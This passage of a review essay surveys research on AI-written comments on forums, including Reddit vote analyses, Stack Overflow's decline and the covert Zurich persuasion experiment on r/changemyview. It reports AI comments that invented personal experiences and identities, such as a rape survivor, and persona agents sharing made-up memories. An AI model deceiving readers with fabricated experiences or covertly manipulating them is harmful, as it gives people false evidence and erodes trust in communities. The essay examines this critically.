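La Cava and colleagues also compared the scores of flagged and other comments. They found 102 subreddit-months (one subreddit in one month) with at least 50 comments of each kind. For each, they drew 1,000 random samples of the other comments, each as large as the set of flagged comments, and tested whether the scores differed. They counted a difference as significant if it reached the 5 per cent level in more than half of the samples. They found a significant difference in 26 subreddit-months, and the flagged comments scored higher in all but one, r/worldnews in June 2023.

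They measured the size of the difference with a statistic called Cliff's delta. It has nothing to do with the deltas on r/changemyview. For a random pair of one flagged and one human comment,

δ = P(flagged comment scores higher) − P(human comment scores higher).

The average δ of 0.28 in r/relationship_advice means that the flagged comment would win 64 per cent of pairs if there were no ties.

The researchers found no consistent difference in the other 76 subreddit-months, three quarters of the total. They could have missed small differences, because with 50 comments of each kind the test can detect only a δ of about 0.23 or more. But a large and general preference for machine-generated comments should have shown up more often.

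Chance alone would produce only about five significant results, split evenly between the two directions, so it does not explain the 26 found. But the evidence is narrower than the 25-to-1 split suggests, because many of the same people write and vote in a subreddit from month to month, so its months are not independent. The paper's table lists only 24 of the 26 cases, and the researchers do not explain the gap. Ten of the 24 come from r/relationship_advice, seven from r/teenagers, three from r/technology, two from r/politics, and one each from r/explainlikeimfive and r/worldnews. Counted by subreddit rather than by month, the split is five to one.

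The r/teenagers cases run from April 2022 to May 2023, so some predate ChatGPT. If the early flags were false positives, those tests compared repetitive human comments with other human comments.

Matching comments only by subreddit and month also leaves out much of what affects votes. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that also matching by topic and the commenter's popularity would be better. Early comments have an advantage, which probably matters here because people who paste in a chatbot's answer can post it within a minute of the question. Flagged comments were also longer, averaging 339 words in the support subreddits, compared with 265 for other comments.

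For posts, the researchers compared scores by quarter and found significant differences in 14 cases. Those flagged as machine-written scored lower in eight of these and higher in six. They scored lower in all four significant quarters in r/CryptoCurrency, while four of the six higher scores came from r/AITAH, where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit's users therefore don't seem to consistently prefer either human or machine-written text.

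Sun and colleagues found that Medium articles flagged as machine-generated received an average of 69 likes and 4.2 comments, compared with 128 likes and 7.4 comments for the rest. The gap remained when they compared writers with similar numbers of followers. People who take more trouble over their articles may both use chatbots less and write better, so the gap does not show that readers dislike machine-generated text as such.

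Wu and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing posts by the same LinkedIn author. A rise of 0.1 in a post's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Going from 0 to 1 would correspond to about 16 per cent more. But ten features of the posts, mainly their greater length and smaller number of links, accounted for 92 per cent of this association. A person who wrote equally long posts with as few links would presumably do almost as well.

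Some of the extra comments on LinkedIn reflect requests for replies rather than interest in the posts. Posts with high AI scores more often asked readers to respond, for instance by commenting "TRUST" to receive something, and posts with such requests had about 60 per cent more comments. Ranking posts by number of replies would place these posts high even if every reply were one word.

None of these studies can show how readers would react to the same comment if only its author changed, which requires an experiment.

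### The fall of Stack Overflow

Language models can make it easier to post. Wu and colleagues followed LinkedIn users and found that those whose AI scores rose markedly posted 10.7 per cent more often in the second half of the follow-up period. But chatbots can also make posting unnecessary, since a programmer who gets a working answer from one doesn't need to ask other people online.

Stack Overflow, the best-known site in the Stack Exchange network, now receives only a small fraction of the new questions it once did, according to figures PPC Land gives from the site's public database.

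| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 Stack Overflow users asked 1,442 questions, 99.3 per cent fewer than in March 2014, the busiest month. That was a third more than in June, but the rise may not be a recovery, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators had had less time to delete July's. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 the count for that month had dropped by about a seventh, to 3,314. Deletions on that scale would explain only part of July's apparent rise.

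The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points out. It fell by 28 per cent between 2020 and 2022, then by 41 per cent in 2023, 49 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. The faster decline fits the spread of chatbots and of AI assistants built into programming software. Ibrahim and Zaki review two attempts to separate the effect of these tools from the earlier trend. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found a 25 per cent fall in activity relative to other websites, while Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14 per cent.

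Stack Overflow also had trouble turning newcomers into people who answer questions, years before ChatGPT was released. Using data from 2019, Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020) found in *From Asking to Answering* that 31.5 per cent of users with at least five posts had never answered a question. Users were less likely to start answering if they belonged to larger topic communities or to communities that gave more downvotes. The researchers also cite a rising share of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign that the average post was getting worse.

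The count covers only new questions. Many people may still read the old answers, and the questions that moved to chatbots may mostly be routine ones that regulars were tired of. But a chatbot's answer is private, so other programmers can't correct it and later readers can't find it.

### Help-seeking on Reddit

If chatbots were replacing public questions in general, Reddit should have lost many of its questions too. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for such a loss in 26 subreddits where people mainly want facts or instructions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They used 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting, for comparison, and compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later. They estimated ChatGPT's effect as

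change in advice subreddits − change in hobby subreddits,

so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

Posts in the advice subreddits rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby subreddits. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 per cent to a rise of about 14 per cent, so the rise may be due to chance. But a fall as large as the one reported for Stack Overflow is very unlikely.

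The researchers then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates, treating each as if it were ChatGPT's release date. For the advice subreddits, these false release dates showed an average effect close to zero, as expected. In six subreddits where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18 per cent relative to the hobby subreddits after ChatGPT's release, but the false dates also showed an average fall of 18 per cent. These subreddits had been shrinking at that rate for at least five years, so the fall after ChatGPT's release is not strong evidence that chatbots had taken over easy questions.

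This casts doubt on earlier studies that compared subreddits only with their own past. Gao and Hahn, for example, used that method and reported a fall of 8.3 per cent in Reddit advice communities.

ChatGPT was still new after six months, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts in the advice subreddits rose by 24 per cent relative to the hobby subreddits, or about 13 per cent after they subtracted an estimate of the earlier trend. They do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google made a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI summaries above its search results in May. Either change could have affected how many people came to Reddit to ask questions.

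Machine-generated posts could also have replaced those of people who left. An 8.3 per cent fall in human posts would be compatible with the results if the machine-generated share of posts had risen by about 5.1 percentage points more in the advice subreddits than in the hobby ones. Using Fast-DetectGPT scores for 274,411 posts, the researchers estimated this difference at 2.1 to 3.4 points, depending on which language model people used. The margins of error reach up to 6.5 points, so a hidden fall of that size is unlikely but possible.

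They applied the same test to 223,775 comments. Using Binoculars, the better detector for comments, they found no faster rise in machine-generated text in the advice subreddits. The estimates were −0.5 points if the text came from GPT-4o and −0.8 if it came from Claude Sonnet 4, both well within the margin of error. Neither detector could reliably recognise comments by the other two models, so they would have missed a rise in comments from those models.

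These results compare one group of subreddits with another, so a 10-point rise in machine-generated comments everywhere would leave the difference between the groups at zero. The raw scores provide weak evidence about the overall level. With the three older models, a 10-point rise in machine-generated posts should have raised the average detector score by about 0.2, but the average fell slightly in every group. The researchers draw no conclusion from this, because changes in human writing over those years may have lowered the scores. Those changes would have to be large to hide a large rise in machine-generated posts.

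The share of posts with at least 200 characters of text rose from 54 to 75 per cent in the advice subreddits and from 21 to 42 per cent in the hobby ones, while comments showed no such increase. Chatbots that help people write their posts could explain the rise, but so could a change in Reddit's software.

Differences between the sites may explain why the number of questions fell on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit. Stack Overflow has strict rules about what people may ask, so anyone unsure whether a question qualifies has a good reason to try a chatbot first. On Reddit, even someone asking about a lease may want to hear from a person who has been in the same position. Subject matter alone does not seem to explain the difference, since Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers.

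## Direct comparisons of AI and human comments

Experiments can measure readers' responses to AI and human comments more directly than archived votes can. They have tested whether comments change people's minds, give useful help, and are good to read. AI comments have persuaded people who had asked for an argument more often than the average human comment did, and raters have preferred AI advice to popular advice from Reddit. Whether readers prefer AI prose depends on who they are.

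### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost 4 million members. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports how often these comments earned a delta.

The researchers had a language model filter out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods of writing a reply. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the chosen reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A member of the team reviewed every comment, either before or shortly after it appeared.

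| Method | What the model had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post and extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

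The AI comments earned deltas between three and seven times as often as the human ones. For the personalised replies, another model inferred the poster's characteristics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Personalisation made no measurable difference, since the personalised and generic rates are only 1.2 percentage points apart. The AI's advantage apparently did not come from sounding like a regular member, because the model trained to write like successful members did about half as well as the others. With roughly 160 posts per method, though, some of that gap may be chance.

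### Problems with the comparison

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded all posts that were later deleted. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that this could explain the entire effect. If people who found the AI's comment convincing were more likely to leave their post up, the analysis would overstate the AI's success.

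If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments won about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. In the worst case, none of the 583 discarded posts would have produced a delta, and the overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, still more than twice the human baseline. The community-aligned rate would fall to about 4 per cent, too close to the baseline to rule out chance. Deletion therefore probably can't account for the whole advantage, but it could account for much of it. The draft does not report whether the researchers left deleted posts out of the human baseline.

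The human baseline averages everyone who replied directly to a post. The subreddit's rules require each such reply to challenge some part of the poster's view, so the average leaves out most jokes and bare agreement. But the rules don't require much effort. Suppose 80 of 100 human replies are quick objections that win a delta 1 per cent of the time, and the other 20 are careful arguments that win one 9.5 per cent of the time. The average would be 2.7 per cent, even though the careful writers would do slightly better than the community-aligned AI.

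The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of these users and 98 per cent of a smaller group of "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Munger calls this ranking meaningless because it controls for neither effort nor truth, and few people are willing to write as much as a language model can. He is right that it does not show that the AI argues better than a person who tries equally hard. But the reason most human replies are less convincing matters little to someone who posts an opinion, because software that writes a full reply every time would still be more likely to change their mind.

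A more serious problem is that some of the comments included invented personal experiences. In one, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and in another, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such stories give readers false evidence, which an honest human commenter could not offer. The experiment therefore measured what a dishonest operator could achieve with a language model, not how well honest AI comments would have done.

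Early comments have an advantage on Reddit, but the researchers say their results held after they accounted for how soon each comment arrived. A delta can also stand for a small change of view, as in an example from the draft where a poster awards one for "factors that I previously ignored". Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded’*, raise the possibility that some of the posters were bots, so that language models were persuading other language models. That could have raised the delta rate only if the bots were common and easily convinced. La Cava and colleagues' estimates suggest that machine-generated text was still a small share of longer Reddit comments in 2024, although they did not measure it among r/changemyview's posters.

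According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, which the researchers took as a hint that AI-run accounts could blend into a community. But within two weeks, Reddit's own systems had "shadow-banned" 21 of the 34 initial accounts, so these accounts could still post but nobody else could see what they wrote. The other 13 remained active. Reddit may have caught accounts that its users missed because it can also see how an account behaves.

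### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed the members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They said they would have refused permission because the subreddit bans undisclosed AI content. They also objected that the researchers had collected personal details about posters without their consent. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

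The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, which reproduces the prompt. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ...". The company banned all the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit later refined its automated detection.

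The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* quotes their argument that "an unaware setting was necessary". The researchers also called the number of comments negligible. The moderators counted about 1,700 over four months, or 14 a day, on a subreddit that receives about 7,000 posts and comments a day.

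The researchers also said in their defence that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. This is hard to accept, because in one of the examples the moderators listed, the AI accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people. A few comments can also do harm if people stop believing that the others are genuine. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sarah Gilbert, the r/AskHistorians moderator, asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

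The university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers then decided on their own not to publish.

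The moderators had asked the researchers not to publish because they thought publication would reward researchers for breaking a community's rules. There is therefore no full paper to settle questions such as which posts disappeared and why. The moderators left the surviving AI comments up for members to read, and other researchers have since analysed them.

### What the AI comments contained

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the comments, half of which were at least 226 words long.

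| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the poster or corrects them | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the other person's identity, such as age, religion or politics | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

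At least 66 per cent of the comments must have contained both agreement and disagreement, because the two shares add up to 166 per cent. A typical comment apparently agreed with part of the post and then argued against the rest.

A language model has no job, childhood or hospital stay to draw on, so if the labels are right, about two-thirds of the comments claimed experience that their writer could not have had. The rape survivor and the trauma counsellor were extreme examples of a common technique. The released comments don't show which of the three methods produced them, and the analysis did not compare comments that won deltas with comments that failed, so it is still unknown how much the invented experiences contributed to the results.

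Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the AI reversed the usual human pattern, because earlier studies had found that most human arguments on r/changemyview contained no appeal to authority. Those studies used other threads, and length could explain part of the difference. If every 50 words of an argument had a 30 per cent chance of containing such an appeal, whoever wrote them, 30 per cent of 50-word comments would contain one, compared with 80 per cent of 226-word comments. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison with human comments from the same threads remains to be done.

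They also looked for eight kinds of faulty reasoning. In the abstract they single out confirmation bias, the dismissal of evidence against one's own view, but it was only the fifth most common, at 24.4 per cent. The most common, at 43.8 per cent, was using a vivid example as if it showed how often something happens. There is no count for human comments, so we can't conclude from these figures that the AI reasoned worse than the people around it.

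Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, made a more direct comparison using r/changemyview posts old enough that language models could not have written them. They had three models answer the posts and used classifiers to look for nine social signals, such as conveying knowledge, offering support or expressing trust in the other person. Human comments that won a delta had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge, and 58 per cent higher odds of stressing similarity with the poster, than those that did not.

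The AI comments used these two signals less often than the human comments that won deltas. Their odds of conveying knowledge were 47 per cent lower, and their odds of stressing similarity were 39 per cent lower. But nearly all of the AI comments expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective".

For each of 100 posts, three paid raters read a comment by GPT-3.5 and a human comment that had won a delta, which meant it had changed the poster's mind. They then chose the one they thought more likely to do so. The majority chose GPT-3.5's comment in 83 cases. But the raters were guessing how a stranger would react, and they may have been judging which text was more polished or agreeable. The majority agreed with 92 of the AI comments and only 66 of the human ones.

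### Persuasion with and without an invitation

The moderators had pointed to a test by OpenAI as a more ethical way to study the same question. The *o3-mini system card*, published in early 2025, describes how the company collected old posts from r/changemyview, had its models write replies, and asked human evaluators to rate the persuasiveness of AI and human replies from 1 to 5. Replies from three of the models were rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, based on 3,000 ratings. No poster received an unwanted AI comment, but the ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than a delta because the evaluators were judging arguments against other people's opinions.

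Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion more directly in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, they compared AI with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

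The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. This supports Munger's point about effort. Speed matters less on a forum than in a live conversation, because people can take as long as they like to reply. But most people won't spend an hour answering a stranger's opinion, while software can write a long answer to every post.

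These participants had entered a conversation in which someone argued with them, much as people on r/changemyview ask others to do. Most people online have not asked for this, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) suggests that whether they have asked makes a large difference. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

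| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. If the subject rarely came up, people in the hidden condition may have heard few arguments, as would most forum users. The Zurich results therefore probably overstate how easily AI comments could change minds in a subreddit about cooking or football, where nobody has invited a debate. But on a forum, unlike in a chatbot conversation, many accounts can appear to agree with each other, and neither study tested the effect of this.

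### Advice that strangers find useful

A comment can be useful without changing anyone's opinion, for example by explaining how to treat a rash or stop putting off work. In the best-known early comparison, from 2023, a team led by John Ayers took 195 patient questions from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where volunteer doctors answer, and had health professionals compare the doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6 per cent of their judgments and rated them as far more empathetic. ChatGPT's answers were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. The doctors were answering strangers for free in spare moments, so their replies are a weak standard for judging ChatGPT.

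*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, comparing AI replies with comments that Reddit users had rated highly. It took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw the highest-scoring comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of scores, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing who had written which. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources and counselling.

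On average, raters scored both models' replies higher than both human comments. They found the AI advice clearer, more supportive and more likely to work, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. The gap widened when they ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every question, so a more capable model does not necessarily give advice that people like better.

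The top comment also got better ratings than the 90th-percentile comment on every question. Votes on r/getdisciplined therefore reflected usefulness to some extent, as an argument for large forums requires. But the top comment still got worse ratings than the AI answer, which software can write in seconds.

The models' training data may have included some of the posts and their replies. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on 20 posts from November 2025, too recent for GPT-4o to have seen. GPT-4o won again, although this time three of the researchers did the rating.

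A second study with 49 raters tested whether AI could improve human advice. The researchers had a language model edit either the top Reddit comment or GPT-4o's reply, either freely or following feedback from the first group of raters. The raters ranked the freely edited human comment best overall, but preferred the freely edited GPT-4o reply for long-term benefit. They ranked the human comment edited according to feedback last on both measures.

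Length may explain part of this. The top Reddit comments averaged 113 words, and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. Free editing nearly tripled the human comments to 317 words, although the researchers had asked for minimal changes. Editing by feedback left them at 120. The long version ranked first overall and the short one last. To separate the effects of length and content, a study would need to have raters compare AI and human advice of the same length.

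Nobody in these studies followed the advice. A teacher can judge whether a plan for someone else's morning routine sounds sensible, but only the person who asked can find out whether it works. The ratings also cover one comment at a time, whereas a thread can include a reply from someone who had the same problem and failed at first, and a follow-up question that shows the original plan was wrong. Even an AI comment that is rated higher in every comparison may add little to a thread that already contains three similar ones.

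### Prose that readers enjoy

There is less evidence on whether AI comments are more interesting than human ones. La Cava and colleagues found that Reddit votes show no consistent preference for either. Experiments with stories and poems come closest to measuring enjoyment, although people read a story in a different frame of mind from a comment under a news item.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers trained in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared short passages by AI and by expert human writers. The two groups disagreed when the models had only instructions and examples to work from, without the extra training on books that the title refers to.

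| Readers | Preferred for writing quality | Agreement among readers (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | Human, by about eight to one in odds | 0.41 |
| College-educated, no such training | AI, in 50 to 62% of trials depending on the model | 0.08 |

The general readers did prefer the AI writing, but only modestly, and they hardly agreed with each other about particular passages. The trained readers had stronger and more consistent opinions. Neither result shows what readers in general like.

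*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same division in earlier research. In one experiment, ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, including Shakespeare. In another, critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above stories by GPT-4. The paper identifies two main types of reader, one made up mostly of lay people who value rich vocabulary and text that is easy to follow.

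This could matter for growing forums, because the readers of a small subreddit about short fiction may resemble the trained group, while those of a default subreddit with millions of subscribers may be more like the general one. AI comments might then be more popular in large communities than in small ones, even if their quality were the same everywhere. This is a guess based on experiments with literature, and nobody in these studies rated jokes, which often earn the highest scores on Reddit.

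### Telling readers that AI wrote it

In most of these comparisons, readers did not know which texts came from AI, but some suspected it. After their raters had ranked the comments, Kumar and colleagues asked them to pick out the ones written by AI. The raters picked GPT-4o's and GPT-5's comments far more often than the human ones, though they also flagged about one human comment in five. They had still ranked the AI advice higher, but this does not show how they would have ranked it if they had known from the start.

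Explicit labels have produced mixed results. Dönmez and Falenska describe a 2023 experiment by Karinshak and colleagues in which people often found AI-written pro-vaccination messages more persuasive than human ones, except when the messages were labelled as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, judging by its title, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. The title of another paper they cite, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, suggests a different explanation, that readers may rate a text higher for having a human author but not lower for being written by AI.

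In a German experiment, labelling a short text about nutrition as AI-generated made no meaningful difference to its ratings (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). But only about 42 per cent of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. If the label lowered ratings by half a point only among those who noticed it, the average would fall by about 0.2 points, which an experiment could easily miss. A small label on a comment that people scroll past may have just as little effect.

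The kind of text may also matter. A fact about vitamins is equally useful whoever writes it, but "I went through this too" is worth much less if the writer didn't. AI labels should therefore hurt comments most when they claim personal experience, as two-thirds of the comments in the Zurich experiment did. The moderators objected partly because members had come to hear from people.

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) reports a small trial on YouTube using an account whose profile described it as an AI agent that fact-checks videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they contained links or disclosed that they came from a bot. Later comments got some likes and replies that agreed with them. One user just answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not respond again. The trial had no human comments for comparison, so it can't show how much disclosure hurt the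 response to the comments. But if filters treat an honest AI account as spam, operators have a reason not to disclose that they use AI.

These experiments also provide little evidence on whether readers tire of generated text. Kumar and colleagues' first raters saw eight comments each, four of them by AI, and Dönmez and Falenska's raters judged eight pairs. Someone who reads 100 comments a day on a forum where 5 per cent are machine-generated sees 35 AI comments a week. "I understand your perspective" may sound considerate at first but automatic by the thirty-fifth time, especially if nearly every AI comment conveys the same attitude. Kalla's experiment lasted long enough for readers to grow tired of such comments, but it measured political attitudes, not enjoyment. To test for this effect, researchers would need to have the same people use a forum with a fixed share of AI comments for several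 weeks and rate a few comments every day. If ratings fell faster for AI comments than for human ones, a preference found in a 20-minute study would be a poor guide to what regular readers want.

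## Controlled discussions with AI participants, and forums of AI agents

Several experiments have compared whole discussions with and without AI, because blind ratings of single comments can't show how AI changes a thread. Some gave people AI writing tools, and others added AI participants to the discussion. Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to study Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents.

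### Tools that help people write

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into groups of five for live text discussions. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Control groups wrote without help. Everyone in the other groups could use one of four tools, all based on GPT-4o. Chat was a chatbot beside the discussion. Conversation Starter proposed ways to respond to a comment, Feedback criticised a draft, and Suggestions wrote three finished replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

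All four tools made comments longer. With Chat, the average rose from 18.8 words to 28.6. Dislikes also increased with every tool, and no tool improved readers' overall opinion of the comments. The table gives some results for each tool.

| Tool | People who used it | Rating of replies, compared with control (1–5 scale) | Odds of getting a reply when the writer used the tool | People whom others suspected of using AI |
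|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 13.8% |
| Chat | 94% | −0.18 (may be chance) | +5% (may be chance) | 38.9% |
| Conversation Starter | 72% | −0.29 | +35% | 37.7% |
| Feedback | 75% | −0.09 (may be chance) | +28% (may be chance) | 39.1% |
| Suggestions | 64% | +0.07 (may be chance) | +5% (may be chance) | 43.6% |

Participants rated how much the replies to their comments had added to the discussion. In the paper's main comparison, ratings were lower with every tool except Suggestions. In the table's regression, which also accounts for age, gender, education, work and politics, only the effect of Conversation Starter is clear. Even that effect's margin of error is probably too narrow, because the regression treats the five people in each group as independent, although they had just talked to each other. The experiment had about 27 groups per condition.

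Conversation Starter had the most contradictory results. It spread participation more evenly within groups and made a comment more likely to get a reply, but the replies in those groups got the lowest ratings. People also found the comments less informative than those in the control groups. People took questions from the tool more often than any other kind of idea. A question such as "What breed is yours?" is easy to answer, so it can bring in replies without making the discussion more informative.

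Chat was the most popular tool, but people seldom copied from it. Only 13 to 16 per cent of their comments overlapped directly with its text. They mostly used it to discuss the subject or check facts, but readers still rated the comments in these groups as less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues suggest that this was because the comments were longer.

People often ignored Feedback when little was at stake. In the discussion about cats and dogs, they posted 42 per cent of their drafts unchanged after reading the tool's advice. Participants in these groups felt they shared values with 42.5 per cent of the others, compared with 33.9 per cent in the control groups.

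Suggestions drew more "love" reactions and more dislikes. People chose the agreeing reply 49 per cent of the time and the disagreeing one 21 per cent, which could make a thread friendlier but less varied. Møller and colleagues conclude that people preferred agreement more strongly on sensitive subjects, but the differences between subjects could be due to chance. The same 83 people made all 1,197 choices, so the choices are not independent.

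The lower ratings may partly reflect suspicion that others were using AI. Participants were not told which comments AI had helped to write, but those who had a tool could guess that the others had one too. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was highest in the Suggestions groups, where ratings of replies did not fall.

The paper also concludes that AI lowers the quality of the later conversation, even among people who do not use it. The comparison between groups can't show this, because every member of a treated group had the tool and may have used it to write the lower-quality replies. A better test would give the tool to one member of each group and ask the other four to rate each other's comments.

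### Agents that reply to people

In November 2026, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (*AI-human hybrid conversations*, 2026) tested AI that takes part under its own account. They asked 221 students on an American marketing course to discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine threads that stayed open for four days. Three threads contained only people. The other six had four AI agents each, and after every two human comments the software picked one agent to respond. In three of these six threads, the agents were "generic" and had no particular character. In the other three, each agent had a "persona" made up of an age group, a gender and a writing style modelled on real Reddit users. The consent form told all the students that AI might take part, but no label marked the agents' comments.

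| | People only | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who got no reply from anyone | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies from other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity of the students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Far fewer students went unanswered in the threads with AI, but the first row includes replies from the agents. The generic agents did not get people to answer each other more often. With generic AI there were only 0.35 human replies per student, so at least 65 per cent of students got no reply from another person, a slightly larger share than in the threads without AI.

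Chakraborty and colleagues report that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got a later one had usually left by then. In the threads without AI, nobody got a reply that quickly. The researchers conclude that fast replies keep people in the discussion. If so, more students should have posted a second time in the threads with AI, but the share was nearly the same with and without AI. Students who were going to stay anyway may have been more likely to still be there when a fast reply arrived.

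The students' posts were more varied when AI took part. The similarity measure compares the meanings of the first 15 human posts in a thread and would be 1 if they were all identical. In threads without AI, students kept returning to football and "Friendsgiving", a Thanksgiving meal with friends. Threads with AI also covered films, games and other holidays. The agents' questions may have added variety by prompting students to continue their own stories. When a student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving dinner, a generic agent asked whether there was enough left to save the meal, and the student returned to continue the story.

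This result depends on only three threads per condition, and students in the same thread influence each other. If one early post about football prompts ten more, that thread's similarity rises a lot, raising the average for its condition. The figures also leave out the agents' comments, which made up about a third of the threads they joined, so it is unknown whether the whole thread became more varied for a reader.

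Generic agents asked questions in 68 per cent of their comments and seldom wrote about themselves. Agents with personas used "I" or "my" in 94 per cent of theirs, often to share invented Thanksgiving experiences. The AI comments in the r/changemyview experiment similarly included invented personal experiences. Students answered 31 per cent of the generic agents' comments and 24 per cent of those from agents with personas. They felt more heard only with the generic agents, and their other ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions.

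The students could not tell whether AI was present. In the threads without AI, 61 per cent believed that someone was an AI, compared with 64 to 66 per cent in the threads with AI. The warning on the consent form may have encouraged this suspicion.

### A bot that raises missing arguments

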